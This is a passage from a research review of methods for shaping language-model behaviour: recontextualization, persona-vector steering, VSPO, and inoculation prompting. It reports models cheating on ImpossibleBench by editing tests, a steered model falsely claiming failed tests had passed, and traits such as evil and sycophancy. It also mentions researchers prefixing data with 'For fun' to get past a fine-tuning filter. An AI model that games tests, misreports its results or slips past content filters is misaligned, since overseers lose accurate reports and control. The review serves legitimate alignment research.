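|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 60.1 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary, neutral prompt | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Discouraging prompt, then neutral | 55.5 | 31.9 |
| Discouraging prompt, then encouraging | 55.4 | 30.0 |
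| Neutral prompt, then encouraging | 55.5 | 29.3 |

All three recontextualized models lost about two more points on IFEval than the ordinary one. The version with a neutral training prompt lost nothing on AlpacaEval, perhaps because it was never trained to disobey an explicit request. Recontextualized models are also less likely to misbehave when asked to, which is often desirable but can hinder developers who want to study the misbehavior.

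The benefit might also fade over long training runs, because the two prompts produce increasingly similar responses as the model learns to behave well under the permissive one. If the difference disappeared, the method would become ordinary training on the flawed reward. Azarbal and colleagues raise this possibility but haven't observed it.

Finally, to write the prompts, the developer has to guess at least roughly how the model will misbehave. Azarbal and colleagues reply that the guess needn't be precise. In the experiment on evaluation criteria, a general instruction to overfit to the criteria worked better than one naming the exact cheat for each task. Both instructions began with "For fun" because OpenAI's fine-tuning service otherwise blocked the data. But even the general instruction identified the broad kind of misbehavior, and in every experiment the researchers knew about the flaw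 in advance.

General prompts may work less well for more complicated misbehavior. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes trying inoculation prompts on a dataset of realistic reward hacks. Simple prompts didn't cleanly reduce misaligned behavior, and the only prompt that eventually worked was based heavily on the one used to generate the dataset. The post argues that if prompts need to be this detailed, recontextualization would be less useful too.

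Recontextualization may need a more specific prompt than reinforcement learning that uses the permissive prompt for both generation and training. If a model hacks after being told to hack the tests, the instruction probably caused the hack, and training can strengthen that connection. A hack that occurs despite a prompt against hacking may be a different kind that the permissive prompt would not have produced. Training on it under the permissive prompt may then make that hack more likely in general instead of tying it to the prompt. Azarbal called this "a very clear story" for why using the permissive prompt in both steps might work better.

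## Vectors extracted from prompted behavior

The methods above transfer a prompt's effect through a model's responses or their probabilities. A developer can also extract the effect from the model's activations as a vector, a list of numbers, and add it to the activations later without the prompt. This doesn't change the weights, and scaling the vector can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect. But one vector holds much less information than a prompt, so a developer needs to know which parts of the prompt's effect it keeps.

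### Computing and using a vector

A persona vector is a vector for a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, repeated it for traits such as evil and sycophancy, in four steps:

1. A model answers questions that could bring out the trait, once under a prompt that asks for the trait and once under a prompt that asks for its opposite.
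2. A second model judges the responses, and the researchers discard those that don't match their prompt.
3. The model to be steered reads the remaining responses, and the researchers average its activations over all response tokens, separately for each layer.
4. At each layer, they subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait.

They then choose one layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). Heyman and Vandeputte used the same method with 20 questions, five instructions per side and ten responses to each combination of question and instruction, which gave 1,000 responses per side before filtering.

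Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Suppose they contained only three, and the trait was flattery.

| Prompt asks for | Average activation over the response | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | (3, 5, 2) | Keep |
| Flattery | (5, 5, 2) | Keep |
| Flattery | (1, 2, 2) | Discard, because the response was candid |
| Candor | (0, 1, 2) | Keep |
| Candor | (2, 1, 2) | Keep |

The averages are (4, 5, 2) for flattery and (1, 1, 2) for candor. Subtracting them gives the vector (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. The third number might track formality, which both prompts raise equally, so it cancels. Without the judge, the flattery average would include a response that was prompted to flatter but didn't, and the vector would be shorter, at (2, 3, 0).

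Because the two sides contain different responses, the vector includes the difference between reading flattering text and reading candid text, as well as any direct effect of the prompt.

To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of the vector at every token:

steered activation = activation + strength × vector

With a strength of 0.5, an activation of (2, 1, 2) becomes (3.5, 3, 2). A negative strength suppresses the trait, and Lambert explains that this could correct an unwanted change from fine-tuning. Developers can also add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning to keep the trait out of the weights.

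The projection measures how far an activation lies in the vector's direction. Dividing the example vector by its length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the projection of (2, 1, 2) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Flattering responses have an average projection of 6.4, compared with 1.4 for candid ones, so a developer can monitor the projection for signs of flattery.

A developer can also steer only when the projection crosses a threshold. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compares plain addition with caps, which lower any projection above the threshold, and floors, which raise any projection below it. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), a cap of 4 would leave (2, 1, 2) unchanged, since its projection is 2, and change (4, 5, 2), whose projection is 6.4, to about (2.6, 3.1, 2).

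### What a vector keeps of a prompt's effect

According to Heyman and Vandeputte, a fixed vector at one layer would reproduce a prompt's effect only if the prompt moved activations in a single direction and by the same distance at every token. But the distance varies from token to token. With a sycophancy prompt, it is largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn either way.

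Suppose a prompt moves four tokens by 0, 0, 0 and 4 units. If a vector must move every token by the same amount, the best amount is the average, 1 unit. It is wrong by 1, 1, 1 and 3 units, for a total error (root sum of squares) of 0.87 relative to the size of the prompt's effect. No steering has an error of 1. A vector strong enough to match the fourth token has an error of 1.73, so its result is further from the prompted model than no steering.

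To get closer, Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength vary. Their method computes it from each token's own activation:

strength = max(0, activation · w + b)

Training adjusts w, b and the vector so that the steered activations match the prompted ones, using only responses in which the prompt worked. The table shows how strongly three models expressed a trait, scored out of 100 and averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The steered models were as coherent as the prompted ones.

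| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| One layer, average difference | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, fixed vector trained to match the prompt | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, varying strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, fixed vectors trained to match the prompt | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

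The ordinary persona vector, in the second row, had less than half the prompt's effect. Varying the strength helped considerably at one layer, but hardly mattered when the researchers steered every layer. This may be because the model moves the added signal to the tokens where it belongs. A fixed vector at one layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, but the error shrank in later layers.

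Steering at every layer with varying strength brought the activations closer to the prompted ones than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. Some of what a vector does not reproduce may therefore be specific to the prompt's wording.

Vectors work well for broad traits like these but not for detailed instructions. Phi-3-mini followed formatting instructions 72.5% of the time when they were in its prompt and 11.9% of the time when they weren't. Steering with a fixed vector at one layer left compliance at 11.6%, while steering at every layer with varying strength raised it to 69.0%. For Gemma-2-9B, the best steering result was 71.9%, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Some instructions include a number, such as a request for three sections, which a single vector for "sections" can't specify. Heyman and Vandeputte describe their method as a replacement for single instructions, not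 for whole system prompts.

Meek and colleagues tried to make a vector from a longer text. They wrote principles against reward hacking and tested Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems with faulty tests that a model can pass only by cheating. The model cheated on 27% of problems without the principles and 2% with them in the prompt. The researchers then averaged the model's activations where its reasoning mentioned the principles, and subtracted the average for the rest of its reasoning.

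The words most closely associated with the resulting vector included "compliance", "refuse" and "disclaimer". The vector seems to have kept a general readiness to comply but lost the individual principles. Floors based on it tended to work less well than caps on a vector computed from examples of hacking and declining to hack. Those caps cut cheating to 3% or lower. A vector optimized directly against hacking reduced cheating to 0%, but it was trained on labeled examples instead of the written principles.

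### Sensitivity to layer, strength and question

How much a prompt contributes at each layer gives some guidance on which layer to steer. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this contribution and found that, in eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer Chen and colleagues had found best for steering was either the last one with a large contribution or the one right after it. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, an online post, found that success depended mainly on the layer and the quality of the contrasting examples. It attributes losses in general ability to steering every token equally, and proposes steering only tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side.

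A stronger steering vector produces more of the trait but less coherent text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed vector trained to match the prompt scored 50.1 for trait expression when the model stayed as coherent as the prompted one, and 89.0 when the researchers let coherence fall to 80 out of 100. Without a measure of coherence, a trait score is therefore weak evidence that a vector matches a prompt.

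The same vector also has different effects on different tasks. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed an evil vector from descriptions of a character called Alex. Steering with it raised the evil score by 21.5 points out of 100 when the model continued a dialogue, 11.2 when it completed a description and 6.7 when it continued a story. The vectors computed from dialogues and from stories also had their largest effect on dialogue.

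Individual answers varied even more. For the description vector, the standard deviation of the change was 23 to 31 points, larger than the average change in every format. Some of that variation comes from random sampling, but the vector may also have hardly affected many answers, which an average wouldn't show.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also asked when these directions first appear. They computed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. A model at this stage doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers gave it text about Alex to continue and kept only coherent continuations that showed the trait.

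Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method only works once the model writes coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor was barely steerable by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Post-training made some traits harder to bring out, mostly at the DPO stage, but it didn't remove their directions. A prompt that asks an assistant to flatter its user therefore probably draws on something the model learned long before post-training.

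The directions changed a good deal. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. The evil responses also became more sadistic during pretraining.

The main findings held for a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint was 1.4% of the way through pretraining. One exception was the evil trait, where vectors extracted from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Early vectors can still work after training, but a developer can't assume that a particular one will.

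### Steering during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model already produces. If a model almost never writes for experts, a reward for expert writing has little to work with. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, use a vector to supply the missing behavior during training. (VSPO stands for vector-steered policy optimization.)

To build the vector, they had Qwen3-4B answer questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the correct answers in two opposite styles, such as one for experts and one for beginners. The vector is the average difference in Qwen's activations over 200 pairs. Training then repeats three steps:

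1. The model answers each question at several steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3.
2. Each answer gets a reward for correctness plus a bonus of α times its steering strength.
3. GRPO compares the answers to each question and updates the model without the vector.

Like recontextualization, VSPO generates responses under one condition and trains on them under another. Its importance ratio uses the unsteered model in both the numerator and the denominator, and Azarbal and colleagues now recommend the equivalent choice for prompts.

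The bonus depends on steering strength, not on the answer's style. The table shows how this affects five answers, with α = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

| Strength | Correct | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if all five are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | Yes | 0.70 | +0.21 | −1.41 |
| −0.15 | No | −0.15 | −1.58 | −0.71 |
| 0 | Yes | 1.00 | +0.84 | 0 |
| +0.15 | Yes | 1.15 | +1.16 | +0.71 |
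| +0.30 | No | 0.30 | −0.63 | +1.41 |

When some of the five answers are right and others wrong, training mostly reinforces the right ones. When all five are wrong, it reinforces the most strongly steered one. A smaller α wouldn't prevent this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels α. The method therefore relies heavily on the vector representing what the developer thinks it represents.

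The researchers compared VSPO with six alternatives, adapting some that weren't designed to control style. The table shows the main results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Claude scored style on a scale from 0 (for beginners) to 100 (for experts).

| Training | Expert target: style | Accuracy | Beginner target: style | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 44.0% | 26.3 | 44.0% |
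| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers | 45.0 | 66.3% | 21.4 | 64.9% |
| Self-distillation from demonstrations | 33.4 | 61.3% | 20.7 | 59.3% |
| GRPO with a reward for style | 30.6 | 63.5% | 25.8 | 60.1% |
| GRPO with a style prompt during generation | 30.5 | 59.2% | 26.1 | 52.9% |
| VSPO | 64.3 | 75.4% | 12.4 | 73.7% |

The style prompt is the most relevant comparison because the researchers removed it before each update, just as VSPO removes the vector. VSPO's lead was much smaller on a mathematics test, where it scored 46.1 for expert style and the prompt method scored 39.8. For beginner style, the two were nearly equal, with VSPO at 19.9 and the prompt method at 20.1.

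The comparison also gives the vector an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues built it with Claude's help, while the prompt method depended on a 4-billion-parameter model's ability to follow instructions. The beginner prompt in their appendix begins with a request for a solution "at an expert review level". The style scores may also overstate the change, since the sample expert answer defines each basic term and works through all ten options.

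A test of resistance to misleading statements is more convincing because it doesn't need a judge of style. When the user's message pushed a wrong answer, Qwen3-4B still gave the correct one 23.6% of the time. After VSPO, that rose to 64.2%, higher than with any alternative. With ordinary GRPO, a group of sampled answers often contained no correct one to learn from, and steering made one more likely.

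Zhang and colleagues also found that the original model assigned higher probability to steered answers than to prompted or rewritten ones. Training on steered answers therefore requires a smaller change to the model, which may help explain why VSPO learned faster.

### Steering against reward hacking

A vector can also represent a condition that leads to bad behavior. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) suspected that models cheat more when a task is going badly. They prompted models to write 1,774 short stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly, without naming emotions or stating how the task was going. None of the stories involved cheating. The difference in average activations between the two kinds of story gave a "task badness" vector.

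They then subtracted the vector while Qwen3.6-27B worked on an ImpossibleBench task with contradictory tests. The instructions told the model not to modify the tests, so the right response was to report that the task was impossible. In the table, strength is a fraction of the activations' overall length. The last column covers replies to a rejected submission in runs without cheating.

| Strength | Runs with cheating | Replies that pointed out the contradiction |
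|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At a strength of −0.25, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept submitting honest fixes instead of editing the tests. A desperation vector of the same strength lowered cheating only to 64%, and a random vector had no effect. A nostalgia vector lowered it to 83%, so almost any change to the model's mood may account for part of the reduction. On a second task, adding the task badness vector raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

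In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the vector reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting the vector reduced cheating from 42% to 20% on ImpossibleBench but made no difference on a business task with ambiguous rules, where the model didn't seem to treat copying a competitor's work as cheating.

The 0% in the table is misleading. At that strength, Qwen claimed in 13 of 20 runs that a test had passed, even right after reading that the test had failed. The vector suppressed the model's recognition of failure along with its tendency to cheat.

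Developers would get little warning of this from ordinary tests. At a strength of −0.5, accuracy fell by 5.8 points on grade-school mathematics and 3.7 on MMLU-Pro, while instruction following held steady. The model also solved the solvable version of the same coding task in all 20 attempts, because a belief that the tests had passed was correct in that version. A developer who measured only cheating and general ability could have chosen the strength at which the model was least able to report its own failures.

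## Supplying an unwanted trait during training so that the model does not learn it

Training data often teach a model something the developer wants along with something the developer doesn't. For instance, code examples may show good syntax but cheat on their tests. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering both supply the unwanted trait from outside the weights while the model trains on such data. Inoculation prompting puts a prompt that asks for the trait before each training example. Preventative steering adds a vector for the trait to the model's activations. The developer removes the prompt or vector before anyone uses the model.

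### Why supplying a trait can keep it out of the weights

In the running example, a model agrees with false statements 60% of the time without a prompt and 90% of the time with a dishonesty prompt. Suppose 95% of the responses in a fine-tuning dataset agree. Without a prompt, training has to raise the log-probability of agreeing by log(0.95 ÷ 0.60) = 0.46. The dishonesty prompt already raises it by log(0.90 ÷ 0.60) = 0.41, so training under that prompt has to add only 0.05.

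*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a general version of this subtraction. If q is the distribution of responses in the training data, then:

change left to learn = log [q(response) ÷ p(response | question)] − log [p(response | prompt, question) ÷ p(response | question)]

The second term is the prompt-induced shift. Context distillation copies this shift into the weights, while inoculation subtracts it from what the weights have to learn. Ideally, the shift is large for the unwanted trait and small for everything else in the data, so the model still learns the rest.

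As with recontextualization, only experiments can show whether the benefit carries over to conversations without the training prompt.

### The first inoculation experiments

Two teams published the method in October 2025, after discovering that they were testing the same idea. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

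They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misaligned on unrelated questions. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced it for three datasets. One dataset contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset, including writing insecure code, probably because the prompt described malice in general.

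The prompt's effect depended on its meaning. A prompt about a model whose code often has subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment from training on insecure code, but a similar prompt with no mention of errors did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction at keeping the model from learning to respond in Spanish. The same approach was less effective with Alice, a character who writes in capitals.

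Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested four kinds of flawed data:

- programming solutions that worked only on the visible test
- restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance always went with a high rating
- math answers that always praised the user
- Reddit replies that were persuasive but toxic

Inoculation reduced the unwanted behavior in all four cases, usually with little loss of the intended skill. With two of the four coding prompts, a model trained entirely on hacked solutions wrote more correct programs than it had before training.

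The researchers also found that prompts could be chosen before training, because those that produced more of the unwanted behavior in the original model tended to be better at keeping the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. But small changes in wording could still have a large effect. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

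Inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to. In preliminary tests on the coding and Reddit data, it also became less effective with longer training, possibly because training overrode the model's initial understanding of the prompt.

Both papers studied only fine-tuning on fixed examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) tested inoculation in production reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the inoculation reduced the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90%. This figure does not measure the hacking itself. A prompt that permits hacking can also lead the model to try more hacks during reinforcement learning.

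Anthropic has since used the method on released models. Africa and Holmes report that it was part of high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Comparing prompts and vectors at similar strength

Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025 along with persona vectors. Developers usually add the vector at one layer throughout fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three passes through 4,681 malicious responses, which the same model had written when prompted to be evil. GPT-4.1-mini then scored how evil the trained model's answers were from 0 to 100.

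A fair comparison of steering and inoculation requires similar strengths. The strength of steering is the multiple of the vector. To vary the strength of inoculation, the researchers changed the number of prompts from which they picked one at random for each example. More prompts gave a weaker defense, with evil scores of 1.7 for one prompt, 31.6 for three and 75.7 for ten.

To match the methods, they rewrote the malicious responses in capital letters and measured how much of this harmless habit the model still learned. They chose the smallest set of prompts that preserved at least half of the habit, then the steering strength that came closest to preserving the same amount. The table shows evil scores after training on the original data and the share of capital letters after training on the rewritten data.

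| Defense during training | Evil score | Capitals learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 99.4% |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 31.6 | 54.8% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 33.3 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation, one prompt | 1.7 | 2.4% |
| Steering, strength 9 | 2.8 | 9.0% |

At the matched settings (second and third rows), both methods prevented about two thirds of the trait. The stronger settings prevented nearly all of it but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. On a milder dataset, the matched settings were enough to lower the evil score from 34.3 to 2.0 with inoculation and to 1.3 with steering.

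Grant and colleagues tested several neutral and random controls, using prompts or vectors that had nothing to do with evil. If these also worked, a fixed prompt or vector might only be acting as a trigger for the misbehavior.

| Supplied during training | Share of the undefended evil score that remained |
|---|---|
| Random factual sentences | 97% |
| Instructions to be neutral | 95% |
| Sycophancy prompts | 66% |
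| Random vector, same length as the evil one | 98% |
| Sycophancy vector, same length as the evil one | 95% |

Evil scores with the sycophancy prompts ranged from 12.1 to 84.0. The other controls gave almost no protection, so an arbitrary cue isn't enough to keep the model from learning the trait.

Still, a prompt can also block traits it doesn't describe. On the data written in capitals, a prompt that asked only for capital letters cut the evil score to 18% of its undefended level. The model seems to tie much of what it learns to the prompt, even when the prompt describes only part of it. Riché and Warncke (2026) describe this effect across several inoculation setups in the online post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. Rephrasing the prompt during training restored more of the wanted trait but also let through more of the unwanted one. *Don't Inoculate Everything*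 (2026) instead adds clean examples under ordinary prompts, to show the model what to keep doing without the inoculation prompt.

Training details also affect how selective inoculation is. When Grant and colleagues repeated the test with Spanish and capitals on Qwen's own answers, a prompt for Spanish suppressed both traits, reducing capitals from 97% to 3%. With Tan and colleagues' training recipe, which computes the loss only on the response, the model kept 58% of its capitals. When the data were Qwen's translations of English answers, it kept 98%. In the opposite test, a prompt for capitals always suppressed much of the Spanish too.

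**Other models and traits.** The researchers repeated the matching procedure for other cases. In the table, lower scores mean a better defense.

| Model and trait | No defense | Inoculation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 94.2 | 17.8 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 99.3 | 60.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, evil | 90.4 | 2.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, evil | 92.6 | 64.1 | 62.5 |
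| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 90.9 | 0.9 | 55.8 |

Inoculation did better in four of the five cases, but the matches weren't exact. With Qwen3-4B, for example, inoculation also restricted learning of the capitals more, with the inoculated model learning 75% of them and the steered one 98%. The Llama result is harder to explain this way, because inoculation almost eliminated the trait while the model still learned 83% of the capitals, compared with 97% under steering.

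Steering was much better than inoculation at removing a trait the model already had. The researchers took a model with an evil score of 91.7 and continued training it on malicious data. Steering at strength 2 lowered its score by 61.0 points relative to training without a defense, while inoculation with three prompts lowered it by 0.7. For a model that started at 34.3, single prompts lowered the score by 4.8 points relative to undefended training, and steering lowered it by 28.2.

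### Measuring the push toward a trait

Grant and colleagues looked for the cause of these differences in the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if an activation changed slightly. Their measure is:

gradient measure = average over tokens of cos(−∂loss/∂activation, trait vector)

The negative gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would reduce the loss fastest. Its cosine with the trait vector is positive when training pushes activations toward the trait and negative when it pushes them away.

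For example, the vector (3, 4, 0) from the previous section has length 5. If the negative gradient at one token is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, the cosine is (3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 0 × 2) ÷ (5 × 3) = 0.67. Cosines in a real model are much smaller because the gradient has thousands of components, most of them unrelated to the trait.

The researchers took this measurement at layer 20 before any training, on 200 malicious examples.

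| Supplied to the model | Gradient measure for evil | Average loss per token, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.0122 | 3.703 |
| Neutral prompts | +0.0145 | 3.831 |
| Evil prompts | +0.0023 | 3.358 |
| Evil vector, strength 2 | −0.0214 | 3.968 |

Without a defense, training pushes the model toward evil. The evil prompts remove most of that push, and the evil vector reverses it.

Training changes weights, so the gradient only approximates how the activations will change. The researchers checked the approximation by taking single training steps. The actual change in the activations pointed partly in the predicted direction, and both defenses shifted it away from the evil vector in most examples at the later layers.

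To test whether this push causes the model to learn the trait, Grant and colleagues changed the gradient directly. At every layer and token, they isolated the part along the evil vector and either forced it to point away from the trait, forced it to point toward the trait, or removed it. The table shows evil scores after one pass through the data.

| Training data and defense | Gradient unchanged | Forced away | Forced toward | Removed |
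|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, none | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Malicious, steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Malicious, inoculation | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary, none | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

The direction of the push matters. Pushing away from the trait nearly prevented the model from becoming evil when it trained on malicious data, and pushing toward the trait made the model evil even when it trained on ordinary data. Without a defense, the same changes along a random direction had almost no effect.

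The manipulation is too crude to use as a defense. Forcing the gradient toward the trait on malicious data lowered the coherence of the model's answers from 89.4 to 31.0 out of 100. Forcing it in either direction for more than one pass made the model incoherent.

### Why a prompt lowers the loss and a vector can raise it

The usual explanation for both methods is that they make the malicious responses less surprising, so there is less for the weights to learn. The losses in the earlier table fit this explanation for prompts but not for the vector. At strength 2, the evil vector raised the loss about as much as a random vector of the same length, yet only the evil vector protected the model.

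A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose the trait depends on a single number, and the data fit best when that number is 5. The model's own value is 2, and a defense adds some amount during training:

loss = (own value + added value − 5)²

| Added value | Loss before training | Push on the model's own value | Own value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Up | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | Up | 4 |
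| 3 | 0 | None | 2 |
| 7 | 16 | Down | −2 |

A good inoculation prompt supplies about as much of the trait as the data contain, as in the third row, so the loss is low and training changes the model's own value little. If a strong vector supplies too much of the trait, as in the last row, the loss rises and training reduces the model's own value to compensate. When the developer removes the vector, the model is further from the trait than it was before training.

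As Grant and colleagues increased the steering strength, the loss fell until about 0.75 and then rose. The gradient measure changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. These results agree because, by the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to steering strength is the sum, over tokens, of the loss gradient's component along the steering vector. Past the minimum, the steering overshoots, so the loss rises and the gradient pushes the model away from the trait.

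Higher strengths protected the model better even though they raised the loss. The evil score after training was 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9.

The researchers also measured each trained model's activations along the evil vector after removing any defense used in training. Compared with the original model's activations, these had shifted 5.7 units toward evil after undefended training and 2.2 units toward evil after training with inoculation. After training with steering, they had shifted 7.0 units away from evil.

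This can also account for the difference on existing traits. In the simplified case, a model whose own value is 5 would still end at −2 if the vector added 7. A prompt doesn't add a fixed amount. If the model already assigns high probability to malicious responses, an evil prompt lowers the loss only slightly and creates little pressure for training to weaken the trait.

### What the gradient leaves unexplained

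Inoculation reduces the gradient along the evil vector to nearly zero, but that can't be why it works. When Grant and colleagues removed this part of the gradient without any other defense, the model became just as evil as when they left it in. Removing it during inoculation didn't weaken the protection either. The model must therefore be able to learn the trait through other directions, and inoculation must affect those too.

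For steering, removing the same part of the gradient raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the 90.0 reached without a defense. So the reversal explains only part of steering's protection.

The size of the gradient change is also a poor guide to how well a defense will work. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector changed the gradient measure almost 16 times as much as inoculation did but gave much weaker protection. Steering at strength 2 against a habit of answering in Spanish left the measure slightly positive but still blocked the habit completely.

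The measure also doesn't explain why one prompt works better than several. A set of prompts had about the same average effect on the gradient at each step as its individual members. The researchers suggest that consistency across training steps matters, which a measurement at one step can't show.

The measure can still be a low-compute check before training. It correctly predicted that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that a sycophancy vector would give little protection against evil. On sycophantic data, the evil vector at strength 5 lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. On malicious data, the sycophancy vector at the same strength lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4.

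### Changes in refusal behavior

Developers often judge preventative steering by whether it suppresses the trait without reducing general ability. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also measured whether models refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught hallucination and increased the steering strength from 0 to 3. The attack success rate in the table is the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench safety test that the model complied with.

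| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The vector for hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals had occurred by strength 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points within any series, so a developer who checked only general ability and hallucination would have missed the change in refusals.

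In this case the side effect was mostly beneficial. Training on the hallucination data may have weakened refusals, since without steering, attacks succeeded much more often after this training than after training on sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may largely have counteracted this. One possible reason is that prompting for hallucination means telling the model to answer when it should decline, so the vector may include a general willingness to answer.

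At the higher steering strengths, the Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of unsafe prompts on XSTest, another safety test.

Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, while the StrongREJECT score improved. Each result comes from one training run and has no confidence interval, so the small sycophancy effects could be noise. The hallucination effect was much larger and appeared in all three models.

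### Traits that a prompt can't produce

If an inoculation prompt doesn't change the model's behavior, its shift is zero, so subtracting it removes nothing. In the running example, a model unaffected by the dishonesty prompt would still agree 60% of the time, and training would have to supply the full 0.46.

A prompt can fail to produce the requested behavior. A safety-trained model may refuse to write hate speech, and a base model, which hasn't had post-training, may not follow instructions reliably. A model also can't use a skill it hasn't learned just because it is told to.

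At least one model, the base model Qwen-2-7B, appears to be an exception. None of the coding prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried made it hack before training, yet inoculation with those prompts still reduced hacking. The training examples may have taught the model to follow the prompt early enough for the prompt to help. But the researchers couldn't use their selection rule here, because every prompt had produced the same result before training.

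Persona vectors can have a similar problem, since they are usually computed from responses to a prompt. Grant and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for 1,000 evil responses, and their judge rated none of them evil. The resulting vector represented the difference between refusals and ordinary answers, and steering with it gave no protection. They got a usable vector by having the model read another model's evil responses.

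### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues avoid the need for a prompt by training the unwanted trait into a temporary low-rank adapter. Their method has three steps:

1. The developer trains an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. The developer freezes this adapter and trains a second one, the task adapter, on data that show both the wanted and unwanted traits.
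3. The developer discards the inoculation adapter and keeps the task adapter.

Like a prompt, the first adapter makes the unwanted parts of the data less surprising to the model, and it lowered the loss at the start of the second step. A random adapter of the same size gave almost no protection. An adapter for an unrelated trait gave some protection but also reduced the wanted trait, so part of the effect may come from tying behavior to whichever adapter is present.

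The researchers also tested two variants. A gated adapter learns how strongly to apply the unwanted trait at each token. A complementary-gated adapter also adjusts the strength of the task adapter, in the opposite direction.

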